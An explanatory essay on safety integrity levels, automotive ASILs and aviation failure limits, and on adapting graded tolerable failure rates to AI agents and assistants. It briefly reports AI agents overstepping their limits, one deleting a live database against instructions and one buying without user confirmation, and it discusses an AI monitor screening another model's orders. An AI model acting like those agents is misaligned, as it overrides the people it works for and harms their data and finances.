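# Safety Integrity Levels and Tolerable Failure Rates as Templates for AI Alignment Thresholds

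## Graded safety targets and the question of applying them to AI behaviour

A graded safety target limits how often a system may fail, and the limit tightens as the harm from a failure grows. Engineers set such targets for chemical plants, railways, cars, aircraft and buildings. The most widely used scheme is the international standard IEC 61508, which defines four safety integrity levels (SILs). Each level is a range of permitted failure rates for a single safety function, which is a specific protective action such as closing a valve when pressure is too high. Since about 2020, several researchers have asked whether a similar scheme could be used to specify how reliably an AI system must behave.

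Applying graded targets to AI means deciding how often a system may misbehave, and whether that limit should be the same for a writing assistant as for an agent (an AI system that takes actions by itself) that orders medicines for a hospital ward. If the writing assistant invents a quotation, a user who checks it loses a few minutes, but an agent that orders ten times the right dose can kill a patient. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, argue that the reliability requirement should rise with the agent's autonomy. A person who reviews the output before it takes effect catches many of the errors, and coding assistants used with this kind of review have spread widely despite imperfect reliability. When the output is the final action, every failure takes effect. In their view, an agent that succeeds on 90% of its tasks and fails unpredictably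 on the rest may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system.

An AI assistant made by the software company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it, and OpenAI's Operator agent made a purchase without the user's confirmation. An average success rate counts each of these as one failed task, the same as a formatting slip. Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each of a set of general-assistant and customer-service tasks. They found that accuracy had improved much faster than reliability, by which they mean steady results from run to run, tolerance of reworded instructions and a sound sense of when an answer is likely to be wrong. The newest models broke far fewer rules than the older ones, but no measurement can show whether they broke few enough until someone sets a target.

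### The basic terms

The definitions of hazard and risk below follow the safety engineering standard IEC 61508, as quoted in Fowler's *IEC 61508 Viewpoint on System Safety in the Transport Sector* (2022). The definitions of severity, exposure and failure follow the automotive standard ISO 26262, whose terms appear in Ansys' *ISO 26262 Definitions*, a help page for engineering software. The term "behavioural failure" is an addition for AI.

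| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | A potential source of harm | An agent has the authority to order a lethal quantity of a drug |
| Severity | The extent of the harm | A patient dies, as against a patient who gets a painkiller an hour late |
| Exposure | Being in a situation where a failure could cause harm | One ward orders high-risk drugs forty times a day, another once a month |
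| Risk | The probability of harm combined with its severity | Each order carries a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal overdose |
| Failure | Loss of the ability to perform a function as required | The agent does not place an order that a doctor has signed |
| Random failure | A failure from physical wear or chance breakdown | A memory chip in the hospital's server burns out |
| Systematic failure | A failure built in by specification, design or training, which recurs whenever the triggering conditions do | A program reads micrograms as milligrams, so every such order is a thousand times too large |
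| Behavioural failure | An act or output of an AI system that violates what it was meant to do or avoid, with no component broken | The agent orders penicillin for a patient whose record lists an allergy to it |

Risk is often calculated as probability times severity. Rabanser and colleagues use the probability that an agent breaks a rule and the average severity of the breaches, counting a low-severity breach as 0.25, a medium one as 0.5 and a high one as 1. An agent that breaks a rule in 2% of its tasks, with an average severity of 0.5, has a risk of 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01 per task. They keep this figure out of their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does something catastrophic in the remaining 1% could still get a fairly good average.

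ISO 26262 distinguishes performing a function "as required" from performing it as specified, so a part that follows a mistaken specification exactly has still failed. Systematic failures often start with such mistakes. ILO Encyclopaedia's *Technical Requirements for Safety-Related Systems* (2011) contrasts wear and tear, which causes failures at random times, with errors of specification and design, which cause failures under a particular combination of inputs or a particular environmental condition. Engineers can measure how often a type of chip burns out by watching many chips, but a design error has no such rate. According to IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), the probability of systematic failures "cannot in general be quantified".

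For the purpose of setting a reliability target, an AI system is aligned when it reliably does what it is meant to do and avoids what it is meant to avoid. This definition leaves aside larger questions about whose values the system should serve. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, objects to treating alignment as if it were safety. For Khlaaf, alignment means meeting an intent, and a system can meet its makers' intent perfectly and still hurt people. A self-driving car, for instance, has an ordinary requirement to get into the correct lane for a turn. It needs a separate safety requirement not to cross a lane boundary if doing so would force another road user to brake or swerve hard. Including what a system is "meant to avoid" in the definition partly answers the objection, but only for harms that somebody thought to list.

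### From "safe or unsafe" to degrees of risk

Nuclear power shows most clearly why engineers stopped asking simply whether a system is safe. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021), by the historian of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, describes how American regulators at first worked without probabilities. They chose a set of accidents that a reactor had to withstand, demanded conservative designs, and required several barriers between the fuel and the public. As long as everyone believed that the last barrier, the containment building, would hold, they expected even the worst accident to have no consequences for the public, and officials could call a reactor safe without qualification.

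That belief ended in 1966, when experts reviewing two large reactors, at Dresden in Illinois and Indian Point in New York, recognised that a molten core might have enough energy to get through the reactor vessel and breach the containment. Alvin Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, concluded that the industry could no longer call a disastrous release impossible and would have to argue instead that it was so improbable that people should still regard reactors as safe.

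As with reactors, if the worst outcome is possible, an engineer has to answer "no" when asked whether a bridge, car or power station is safe. Because that answer is the same for every design, it doesn't help anyone choose between them. Wellock said in an interview for E&E News' *NRC historian details 'safe enough' reactor debate* that nobody can really say whether reactors are safe, and that the question should be whether they are safe enough. IEC 61508 similarly defines safety as freedom from unacceptable risk, so anything that meets the definition still carries some risk. Under the standard, a risk is tolerable when people accept it in a given context, based on the current values of society.

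An official who must grant or refuse a reactor licence needs a limit on acceptable risk as well as a way to compare risks. In 1967 the British nuclear expert F. R. Farmer proposed a limit line that permitted a lower probability for accidents that released more radioactive iodine. He made the limit especially strict for the largest accidents because he believed that the public minded one large accident more than many small ones. Two years later Chauncey Starr, an engineering dean in Los Angeles, used accident and disease records to try to work out what risks people already accepted in return for a technology's benefits. He also gave the field its standing question, "How safe is safe enough?"

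The staff of the US Atomic Energy Commission set an informal target during a dispute over the failure of a reactor to shut down after a routine disturbance. They wanted the probability of a major accident to be no more than one in a million, and that of any individual accident scenario to be no more than a tenth of that. Splitting a target this way makes it useful to designers, who can then work to an allowance for each kind of accident. In the same dispute, General Electric put the odds of the shutdown failure at less than one in 400 trillion, while experts in the United States, Canada and Britain put them between one in 100 and one in 10,000. The commission's adviser Stephen Hanauer called the company's figure nonsense, but confirming that the staff's own goal had been met would have taken generations of operating experience.

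Other industries have set targets of the same form. The American aviation regulator's circular *AC 25.1309-1A* (FAA, 1988) calls for a "logical and acceptable inverse relationship" between the probability of a failure condition in an aircraft system and its severity. *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Uncertainty and Risk* (Zamalloa-Chion, 2025) collects numerical limits from fields including dams, carcinogens and rocket launches. The figures for American buildings, which exclude earthquakes, tsunamis and extraordinary events, are roughly as follows when converted to yearly odds of failure.

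| Type of building | Gradual failure that stays local | Sudden failure that spreads widely |
|---|---|---|
| Storage shed | 1 in 8,000 | 1 in 200,000 |
| Home or business | 1 in 33,000 | 1 in 1.4 million |
| School | 1 in 80,000 | 1 in 4 million |
| Hospital | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 10 million |

The limit becomes stricter down the table, as more people depend on the building, and across it, as they have less chance to get out. The permitted frequency of failure is more than a thousand times lower for a hospital collapsing than for a shed sagging. The shed would still be considered safe despite its looser limit.

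### The argument for transfer

Braband and Schäbe (2020), in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, ask whether AI needs a SIL. Braband works for the rail business of Siemens and Schäbe for TÜV Rheinland, a testing and certification company. They start from how engineers assign a level, which is to treat the control system as a black box and consider what happens when it fails. The required level is the same whether the box contains relays, an ordinary program or a neural network, and the contents affect only how an assessor checks that the system has reached that level. An assistance system that a human can always override would normally need no SIL, while a nursing robot that gives out medicine surely would. Braband and Schäbe would then give the AI part of the system's allowance for random dangerous failures, reasoning that a statistical model errs with some probability. Khlaaf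 disagrees on this point, arguing that software fails systematically and that methods made for random failures do not uncover the underlying design problems.

A SIL applies to a function of the whole system, so a designer has some freedom in how to meet it. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) explains that a system can be reliable despite an unreliable component if the designer adds an independent second channel, lets a person intervene, or restricts the conditions of use, for instance by keeping self-driving cars to sunny, dry regions.

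It is hard to tell from the usual figures how much room a designer would need. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), on railways, compares the typical accuracy target for AI models, 80–99%, with the strictest railway level, which allows fewer than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours. The two figures are in different units. A classifier that is 99% accurate and examines one image a second makes 36 errors an hour, and how many of those are dangerous depends on how the train responds to them. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022), from a project called ExamAI, concludes that the SIL concept is generally not sufficient for AI-based safety functions. It also sketches a possible extension in which each level would have its own list of safety measures for a given type of AI.

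The case for carrying graded targets over to AI behaviour depends on six premises. The figures in the examples are invented.

1. **Analysts can grade the harm that misbehaviour would do in a given use.** For the medicine-ordering agent, they can list the ways it might go wrong and rank them, from a late delivery of bandages to a fatal overdose.
2. **Someone with the standing to do so can fix a tolerable frequency for each grade.** A health regulator might accept one late delivery a week and one fatal overdose in 100,000 years of operation. In Britain the ALARP test would also require further reduction until the cost became grossly disproportionate to the gain.
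3. **Testers can define failures and count them.** Two competent pharmacists who read the same log agree on which orders were wrong.
4. **The rate seen in testing holds in use.** An agent that places one wrong order in 10,000 during trials does about the same on a working ward, with real patients and hurried staff.
5. **Failures of separate copies and safeguards are independent enough for engineers to multiply their probabilities.** If the agent gets one order in 1,000 wrong and a checking program misses one wrong order in 100, then one order in 100,000 is wrong and goes through. ISO 26262 defines independent failures by this very property, that the chance of their happening together is the simple product of their separate chances.
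6. **Developers can gather enough evidence to show that the system meets the target.** The record of tests and operation is long enough to tell an agent that meets the limit from one that misses it.

The argument depends on some of the six more than others. Without grades of harm and tolerable frequencies, there is no target. Independence matters most when the case for a system relies on layers of protection or when thousands of copies run at once, and least when one agent works alone. If nobody can count failures or collect enough evidence, the target cannot be checked, but people may still quote it. Zamalloa-Chion, who thinks many people are far too comfortable with the risks of advanced AI, does not want regulators to ask for tiny probabilities and receive fake ones backed by clever experiments.

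## How IEC 61508 turns a tolerable risk into a safety integrity level

IEC 61508 starts from "equipment under control", its term for a machine that can hurt people, such as a boiler, a press or a chemical reactor. In normal use, a boiler's control system turns the burner up and down to hold the working pressure. If the pressure climbs too high anyway, a separate safety function closes the fuel valve.

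As Redmill (2000) describes the process in *Understanding the Use, Misuse and Abuse of Safety Integrity Levels*, analysts first list the hazards that the equipment and its control system create together, then compare each risk with what is tolerable. If a risk is too high, they can redesign the equipment and start again, or add a safety function to reduce the risk. The requirement for each safety function specifies what it must do, for example close the fuel valve within two seconds when the pressure passes 12 bar, and how reliably it must do it. The SIL is a grade for this required reliability.

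A SIL therefore belongs to a safety function. Redmill objects to phrases such as "a SIL 3 pump", because the same pump might cool a reactor or fill a pond, and its failure matters only in the first case. Giving a SIL to a company or an industry makes no more sense. Foord, Gulland and colleagues (2004), in *Applying the Latest Standard for Functional Safety*, report that 281 of the 300 protective functions on a fairly typical offshore gas platform needed no SIL, 18 needed SIL 1 and one needed SIL 2. They treat a requirement for SIL 3 or 4 as a warning that the plant may rely too heavily on its safety system and need a redesign.

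### The two scales

The standard has one scale for functions that are needed once a year or less, and another for functions that are needed more often or run continuously. The risk reduction factor in the table is 1 divided by the PFD, and it shows how many times rarer the function makes the accident.

| SIL | Low demand: PFD | Risk reduction factor | High demand or continuous: dangerous failures per hour |
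|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

Foord and colleagues use a car to explain the need for two scales. An airbag can be broken for years without hurting anyone, because it matters only in a crash. The number of people it fails to protect depends on how often crashes happen and how likely the airbag is to fail in one, so the useful measure is the PFD. Brake failure on the road leads directly to an accident, so the useful measure is failures per hour.

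The figures in the last column are 10,000 times smaller than the PFDs mainly because they are in different units. A year has 8,760 hours, which engineers round to 10,000. A function that must act once a year and fails one time in 1,000 allows one accident in 1,000 years, or about one in 10 million hours. That is 10⁻⁷ per hour, so a PFD of 0.001 corresponds to an hourly rate of 10⁻⁷.

One piece of equipment can have two levels at once. Foord and colleagues describe a function that fails dangerously once in fifty years on average and protects against two hazards, one arising about 25 times a year and the other once in ten years. It reaches SIL 1 against the frequent hazard. The frequent demands also test the function, and they reveal a breakdown within about two weeks (0.04 years). The chance that the function is broken when the rare hazard arises is therefore 0.04 ÷ (2 × 50) = 0.0004, which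 is SIL 3.

Both scales stop at SIL 4. A designer may not claim a PFD below 10⁻⁵ or a rate below 10⁻⁹ per hour for any single safety system. In the 2025 draft of the standard's third edition, IEC describes these limits as the best that relatively complex systems can currently achieve. The second edition, from 2010, is still in force, and the 61508 Association's *Standards Development* page gives early 2027 as the expected date for the third.

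### From a tolerable frequency to a level

Suppose that the pressure in a vessel rises dangerously once in ten years, or 0.1 times a year, and that the vessel explodes unless a safety function acts. Suppose also that the tolerable frequency of an explosion is 5 × 10⁻⁵ a year, or one in 20,000 years. This second figure comes from a judgement about what people will accept, which the engineers take as given. The rest is one division:

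PFD = tolerable accident frequency ÷ frequency of demands = 0.00005 ÷ 0.1 = 0.0005

A PFD of 0.0005 falls in the SIL 3 range and corresponds to a risk reduction factor of 2,000. A function with a PFD of 0.0009 is also SIL 3, but it would allow nine explosions in 100,000 years, when the tolerable number is five. A design could therefore meet a specification that said only "SIL 3" and still miss the target.

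The level also depends on what else protects the vessel. Foord and colleagues put the usual risk reduction factor of a relief valve, a mechanical device that vents excess pressure, at 100 or more. If the same vessel, with the same potential harm, has a relief valve that works independently of everything else, the safety function needs a PFD of only 0.05, which is SIL 1.

### How hardware earns the figure

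A shut-off valve that has seized gives no sign of it until someone tests it or an emergency arrives. If crews test it once a year and repair what they find, a valve that seizes at a random moment stays broken for half a year on average before the next test. The chance of finding it broken at any given moment is therefore about the failure rate times half the test interval:

PFD ≈ λ × T ÷ 2

Here λ is the rate of dangerous failures that go undetected in normal running, and T is the time between tests. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024), a workshop by a cross-industry group that promotes correct use of the standard, gives a valve assembly a λ of 2.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. With a yearly test, the PFD is 0.0000021 × 8,760 ÷ 2, or about 0.009. This barely qualifies as SIL 2 and is about 18 times the pressure vessel's limit. To meet that limit through testing alone, crews would have to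 test the valve about every twenty days.

Designers more often add a second valve to the same pipe, since either one can stop the flow. If the two failed independently, the pair would have a PFD of about 0.0001. The association assumes that 10% of failures have a shared cause that disables both valves, which raises the PFD tenfold, to about 0.001.

The workshop then calculates the PFD of a complete safety function, with three pressure sensors of which two must agree, duplicated logic, and the two valves. The result is 0.00129, a risk reduction factor of 777. The valves account for about four-fifths of the PFD and the electronics for almost none. This calculation assumes that the yearly test finds every fault, but the test in the association's example does not check for internal leaks, which make up 15% of the valve's failures. Allowing for imperfect tests and more shared failures among the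 sensors lowers the factor to 295 for the same equipment. Both results are SIL 2 and fall short of the 2,000 that the pressure vessel needs.

### Risk graphs and layers of protection

The standard does not prescribe a level for any particular function or a method for determining it. A common quick method is the risk graph, a branching chart. The analyst judges how bad the harm would be, how much of the time people are in the danger area, whether they could get away, and how often the event would happen without the new function. These judgments lead to a box containing a SIL, a note that no special protection is needed, or a note that a single safety function will not be enough.

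Each box rests on the same division as before, with two extra factors. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Extension to Chapter 2. SIL Allocation and Allocation Methods*, a set of university lecture slides, give the formula as

PFD = tolerable frequency ÷ (F × P × W)

F is the share of time that people are exposed, P is the chance that they cannot escape, and W is the yearly frequency of the event. In Lundteigen and Rausand's example, the event could kill more than one person and the tolerable frequency is once in a million years. If someone is always present, nobody can escape and the event happens once in ten years, the PFD must be 0.00001. They treat this as beyond SIL 4, so the box means that one function is not enough. If people were present only a tenth of the time, the PFD could be ten times higher.

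Companies have to calibrate the risk graph to their own tolerable frequencies, and the result can still be inconsistent. Lundteigen and Rausand report that a path through the graph meant for a worse case can turn out to represent a milder one. Foord and colleagues recommend the method for sorting a large number of functions quickly, but consider it too coarse for events that might injure one person or kill many. *On the Use of LOPA and Risk Graphs for SIL Determination* (2014) reports that many analysts still use it alone.

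Layers-of-protection analysis (LOPA) takes longer. The analyst lists every cause of an accident, estimates how often each occurs, and multiplies that frequency by the chance that each existing safeguard fails to stop the accident. Lundteigen and Rausand work through the example of a rotor that spins too fast and breaks its casing, killing people nearby. A 1 in the table means the safeguard gets no credit.

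| Cause | Times a year | Control system | Restricted access | Other mitigation | Accidents a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed control fails | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| Loss of load | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| Clutch fails | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0001 |
| **Total** | | | | | **0.0021** |

The tolerable frequency is 0.00001 a year, so a new safety function needs a PFD of 0.00001 ÷ 0.0021, or just under 0.005, which is in the SIL 2 range. The control system counts as protection against a lost load or a broken clutch, but not in the first row, where its own failure is the cause.

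Analysts can credit an alarm with reducing risk by at most a factor of ten, and Foord and colleagues allow even that only if the alarm is independent of the control system and the operator has enough time and something effective to do. Lundteigen and Rausand add that analysts should not count on too many operator responses, because an operator in an emergency may have more tasks than one person can handle.

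These methods can also encourage engineers to leave safety until late in the design. The 61508 Association's *ALARP Framework* (2019) questions whether "SIL determination" has come to mean designing a plant without enough safety and then working out which functions to add. A smaller vessel or a less toxic chemical might have removed the hazard altogether.

### Rigour in development

More frequent tests reduce the chance that a valve is seized when it is needed. They do little to prevent systematic failures, such as a program that closes the wrong valve under certain conditions, so the standard also requires more careful development as the SIL rises. The basics Redmill lists for SIL 1 are a quality system, a repeatable and documented process, thorough verification, and independent assessment. Higher levels add stricter methods, which the standard sets out in tables.

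A function therefore has to meet its target for both random and systematic failures. Engineers calculate a PFD or an hourly rate for random failures. They generally can't do this for systematic failures, so IEC lets a developer treat the target as met once the work satisfies all of the standard's requirements. Critics dispute that step, especially for software. Redmill cites a warning from two other engineers, Hamilton and Rees, against arguing that a system must be SIL 3 because its developers followed the SIL 3 process. Following the process produces evidence, but an assessor still has to judge whether that evidence is good enough.

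### Where a language model would fit

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) distinguishes AI that works inside a safety function, AI that controls equipment protected by conventional safety functions, and AI that helps engineers design safety functions. *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics with an ISO-Compliant Perception-Compute-Control Architecture* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model partly in the design role, where it turns written safety regulations into checks that a computer can run while a robot works near people. A mistranslation would be a systematic failure in the checks, so the rigour requirements would apply to the model's output as they do to a programmer's.

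In operation, a model could be the source of the hazard, the control system or the safety function, and the target is different in each case. If a hospital treats the agent that orders its medicines as the source of the hazard, the agent has no SIL. Its dangerous orders are the demands, and the target applies to whatever protects the patient from them, such as a fixed dose limit in the pharmacy's software. If the agent places forty high-risk orders a day and gets one in 10,000 dangerously wrong, it places about one and a half dangerous orders a year, which is enough to put the dose limit on the high-demand scale.

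A model acts as a control system when it runs equipment that has its own hazards. *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* (2026) reviews research on heating, ventilation and cooling. In four of the papers, a model issues commands directly, but only in low-stakes matters such as comfort settings. None gives a model unsupervised control of functions such as emergency ventilation or boiler shutdown. The review concludes that going beyond advice would require hard-coded fallback controllers, independent sensor watchdogs and software that enforces limits on the model's commands, none of which the current prototypes have. Under IEC 61508, these are safety functions, and the SILs would apply to them. A designer could credit the model itself with a risk reduction factor of at most ten, because claiming more would amount to claiming a SIL for it.

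The requirement changes if the controller has no independent backup. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) distinguishes support uses of language models in cars, such as voice recognition for the entertainment system, from proposals for a model to control the vehicle in response to spoken commands such as "turn right". Cars have their own grading scheme, but on the IEC scale a model that steered without an independent backup would perform a continuous safety function. Even SIL 1 would require fewer than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours of driving.

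The hospital might instead use a second language model as the safety function, to read every order and block the dangerous ones. This monitor could itself cause harm by blocking an urgent order that was correct. Redmill makes the same point about a fire system that discharges into a room full of people when there is no fire. A monitor that misses one overdose in fifty has a PFD of 0.02, which is in the SIL 1 range. At one and a half dangerous orders a year, about 0.03 a year reach a patient, or 3 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is also in the SIL 1 range. If the hospital then extends the agent to ten wards, the hourly rate rises to 3 × 10⁻⁵ and the monitor no longer meets any level, although it still catches 49 dangerous orders out of 50.

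## Grading by severity, exposure and controllability in cars and aircraft

ISO 26262 adapts IEC 61508 to the electronics of road vehicles. Analysts use a lookup table instead of dividing a tolerable frequency by a demand rate. For each dangerous thing a vehicle might do, such as braking for no reason, they rate how badly it could hurt someone (severity), how often the vehicle is in a situation where that could happen (exposure), and how easily people could prevent the harm (controllability). The table converts these ratings into an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from A to D, with D the strictest. Hazards below A need only "quality management" (QM), the manufacturer's ordinary quality process.

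The Volpe National Transportation Systems Center, a US government research body, sets out the classes in a study of steering, brakes and automated lane centring.

| Class | Severity (S) | Exposure (E) | Controllability (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No injuries | Incredible | Controllable in general |
| 1 | Light or moderate injuries | Very low probability | Simply controllable |
| 2 | Severe injuries, survival probable | Low probability | Normally controllable |
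| 3 | Survival uncertain, or death | Medium probability | Difficult or impossible to control |
| 4 | – | High probability | – |

The exposure rating excludes how often the fault occurs. Controllability covers anyone who could react in time, including passengers and people near the car.

If no rating is zero, adding the three class numbers gives the level in the table: 10 is ASIL D, 9 is C, 8 is B, 7 is A, and anything lower is QM. A hazard with a zero in any column needs no ASIL.

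Suppose a car brakes fully at 130 km/h on a clear motorway. The car behind may hit it hard enough to kill someone (S3), motorway driving is a normal part of the car's use (E4), and neither driver has time to prevent the collision (C3). The sum is 10, which is ASIL D. If a reversing light fails instead, a pedestrian hit at walking pace might be severely injured (S2), but reversing in the dark is a small part of driving (E2), and a driver can look round, go slowly and stop (C1). The sum is 5, which is QM, and the rating would be the same if the pedestrian could die.

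### What the level requires

Like a SIL, an ASIL determines how rigorous the development must be and how often the hardware may fail at random. The hardware limit is 10⁻⁸ failures per hour for ASIL D and 10⁻⁷ for ASIL C. ASIL B has the same figure as C, but only as a recommendation, and ASIL A has no numerical target.

The table depends on a judgement about what risk is tolerable but doesn't state it. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the safety method behind BMW's first eyes-off driving system, which works in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. Working backwards from the table and the hardware limits, the paper puts the tolerable risk in the range of 10⁻⁵ a year, or 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour for a car driven 400 hours a year. A manufacturer cannot enter a different figure into the table, such as one based on how safely people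 drive in the same traffic. The table also treats each hazard separately, so the limit for each is the same whether a vehicle has five hazards or fifty.

Three coarse ratings can also obscure how demanding a requirement is. In an example by Werling and colleagues, the car ahead of an automated car swerves around a vehicle partly blocking the lane. This happens once in 50 hours of driving, and if the automated car does not react, it always crashes, with a 10% chance of a death. To keep deaths from this cause to one in a billion hours, the system may fail to react only once in two million such encounters. The hazard is rated S3, E2 and C3, for which the table requires only ASIL B.

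### Dividing a level between two parts

Under ISO 26262, designers can sometimes meet a strict requirement with two parts developed to less strict levels, a method called decomposition. Two ASIL B parts can meet an ASIL D requirement if they are sufficiently independent and each can meet the original requirement alone. For example, a car might brake hard only when two separately designed controllers both request it, so either controller can prevent a false stop. But if the controllers' designers worked from the same mistaken specification, both controllers could request the same false stop, and the decomposition would not be valid.

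Werling and colleagues show how much independence is worth. In their example, a car brakes for a pedestrian when at least two of three sensors (a camera, a radar and a lidar, which measures distance with laser light) detect one. In 1,000 encounters the sensors miss zero, one and two pedestrians. Allowing for the small sample, the estimated miss rates are 1, 2 and 3 in 1,002. If the misses are independent, the chance that at least two sensors miss the same pedestrian is about

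(1 × 2 + 1 × 3 + 2 × 3) ÷ 1,002² = 0.000011

Reaching the same estimate by testing the whole car would take about 100,000 successful stops, a hundred times as many encounters. But the multiplication gives too low a figure if glare, fog or an unusual posture affects more than one sensor. BMW's engineers train the sensors' neural networks on separate data to make shared misses less likely.

Even so, the sensors do not qualify for decomposition, because each will sometimes miss a pedestrian and so cannot meet the original requirement alone. Each must therefore keep the full ASIL. Any AI component with a known error rate has the same problem.

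### Aircraft

Aviation regulators set the target by severity alone. In August 2024, the US FAA's *System Design and Analysis* replaced its 1988 circular. The new circular gives limits for large aeroplanes as average probabilities per flight hour.

| Failure condition | Typical effect | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | None |
| Minor | Discomfort, slightly more work for the crew | 10⁻³ |
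| Major | Possible injuries, much smaller safety margins | 10⁻⁵ |
| Hazardous | A few serious injuries or deaths among people other than the flight crew, or a crew too overloaded to rely on | 10⁻⁷ |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ |

A limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour allows one catastrophe of a given kind in a billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flying. No single failure is allowed to cause a catastrophe, so manufacturers usually meet the limit by designing systems in which only a combination of failures would cause one. If a hidden fault is present one time in 1,000 and a second failure occurs once in a million hours, the two coincide about once in a billion hours, provided they are independent. For design errors, the FAA relies on development methods that are more rigorous where the possible harm is greater.

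A fatal hazard in a car can be rated anywhere from QM to ASIL D, depending on exposure and controllability. In an aircraft, a failure that would kill two people has the same limit however skilled the pilots are. A failure that overloads the crew does belong in a more severe class, but the FAA does not consider it feasible to calculate the probability of crew error. Manufacturers instead have to show that the crew will recognise the problem and can deal with it in time without excessive work. If they cannot show this, they must change the task or the system.

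### Harm when nothing has broken

ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 3* (2018) covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electronics, but not how well the electronics perform when they work as designed. For example, a camera with no fault can still miss a pedestrian in low sun. Carmakers use a separate standard, ISO 21448, for harm caused by the limits of a sensor or algorithm, or by an incomplete specification.

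Yang and Wang (2025), in *Taming Silent Failures*, simulated such limits with a neural network that detects pedestrians. They required it to detect a nearby pedestrian with high confidence in at least 90% of video frames. It met the requirement in 99 of 100 ordinary runs, but failed in 31 of 100 runs with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians. No part had broken, and the network gave no error signal. A separate monitor that checked the output against the written rule caught 29 of the 31 failures. In the other two, the network confidently classified a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue, which the rule did not cover.

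The two standards work well together when a driver is paying attention. In Werling and colleagues' example of a lane-keeping system, a violent swerve is uncontrollable, so a simple ASIL D limiter restricts how sharply the system can steer. A gentle drift out of the lane is easy to correct and might be acceptable once in 1,000 hours, a rate that road tests can check. Without an attentive driver, the software that interprets the road has to prevent both. Werling and colleagues say that ISO 21448 recommends working down from an acceptable risk for the whole vehicle to a target for each component, but is vague about how.

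ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, extends both standards to AI, with guidance on training data, testing and ways to contain failures. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg et al., 2025) applies it to a model that estimates the charge left in a car's battery. If the estimate is too low, the car may overcharge the battery and start a fire. The paper adds a simple monitor that blocks the model's output when voltage or temperature becomes dangerous. The strict integrity requirement then applies to the monitor, which engineers can check by conventional methods. If the monitor can't stop every dangerous error, part of the requirement also applies to the model.

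Werling and colleagues criticise ISO/PAS 8800 for assuming that someone has already divided the vehicle's target among its components. Before an engineer can allow a pedestrian detector to miss one person in 10,000, somebody has to work out how often people step into the road, what the other sensors will detect and how many injuries are acceptable. BMW does this by simulating the whole system in each dangerous scenario. Werling and colleagues also point out that ISO/PAS 8800 does not vary its development methods by integrity level, so it does not specify what extra work a model needs under ASIL D compared with ASIL B. DIN's *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety* lists a project on measurement that began in June 2026.

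### Rating three uses of AI

These standards do not cover chat assistants or office agents, but an analyst can try applying the automotive ratings to them. The ratings below are illustrative. "Production access" means permission to change the live system that customers or staff use.

| Use | Dangerous event | A mild case | A serious case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat assistant giving drug advice | It gives a fatal dose as safe | A pharmacist who seldom asks and would spot the error: S3, E2, C1, so QM | A carer who asks every day and cannot check: S3, E4, C3, so ASIL D |
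| Coding agent with production access | It deletes a live database | An online shop's orders: S0, so no ASIL | A hospital's medication records, with no usable backup: S3, E4, C3, so ASIL D |
| Agent that pays invoices | It pays a fraudster | Rated on injuries: S0, so no ASIL | Rated on an invented scale of financial loss, with instant payments: S2, E4, C3, so ASIL C |

The same model can therefore belong at either end of the scale. Even an ASIL D rating would not set a permitted rate of bad answers or deletions, because its limit of 10⁻⁸ per hour applies to random hardware failures.

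Severity is the easiest rating to adapt, but it needs new classes. The automotive scale counts only injuries, so bankruptcy caused by an invoice agent would be rated S0. Somebody would have to decide how large a loss deserves the same precautions as a broken leg, and recalibrate the table, which reflects a judgement about road injuries.

Exposure is harder to rate, because analysts need a list of situations before they can estimate how common each one is. The Volpe National Transportation Systems Center used 48 driving scenarios for lane centring and 201 for brakes, and carmakers can check such estimates against records from cars already on the road. A general-purpose assistant has no comparable list, and its exposure can change quickly when people use it in new ways. Suppose one conversation in 500 is about a drug dose. If a pharmacy chain then builds the same model into its app, most conversations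 in the app may be about doses. A rating therefore has to apply to a particular product and its users, and analysts need to revise it when either changes.

A developer can limit exposure by narrowing the operational design domain, the conditions and uses for which a system has been designed and assessed. In one of Werling and colleagues' examples, the designers give up automatic lane changes because the sensors could not realistically meet the required failure rate. A developer could likewise have a chat assistant refer all dosing questions to a pharmacist. But a car can enforce a 60 km/h limit with a speed sensor, whereas the assistant has to recognise dosing questions and may miss some.

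The FAA exempts emergency exits and cabin lighting from its usual probability analysis because evacuations vary so much that it could not define scenarios for calculating their probability. It requires particular design features or reliability demonstrations instead. For an assistant with unpredictable uses, a regulator could likewise require a fixed safeguard, such as a dose limit in the dispensing software, without estimating how often people will need it.

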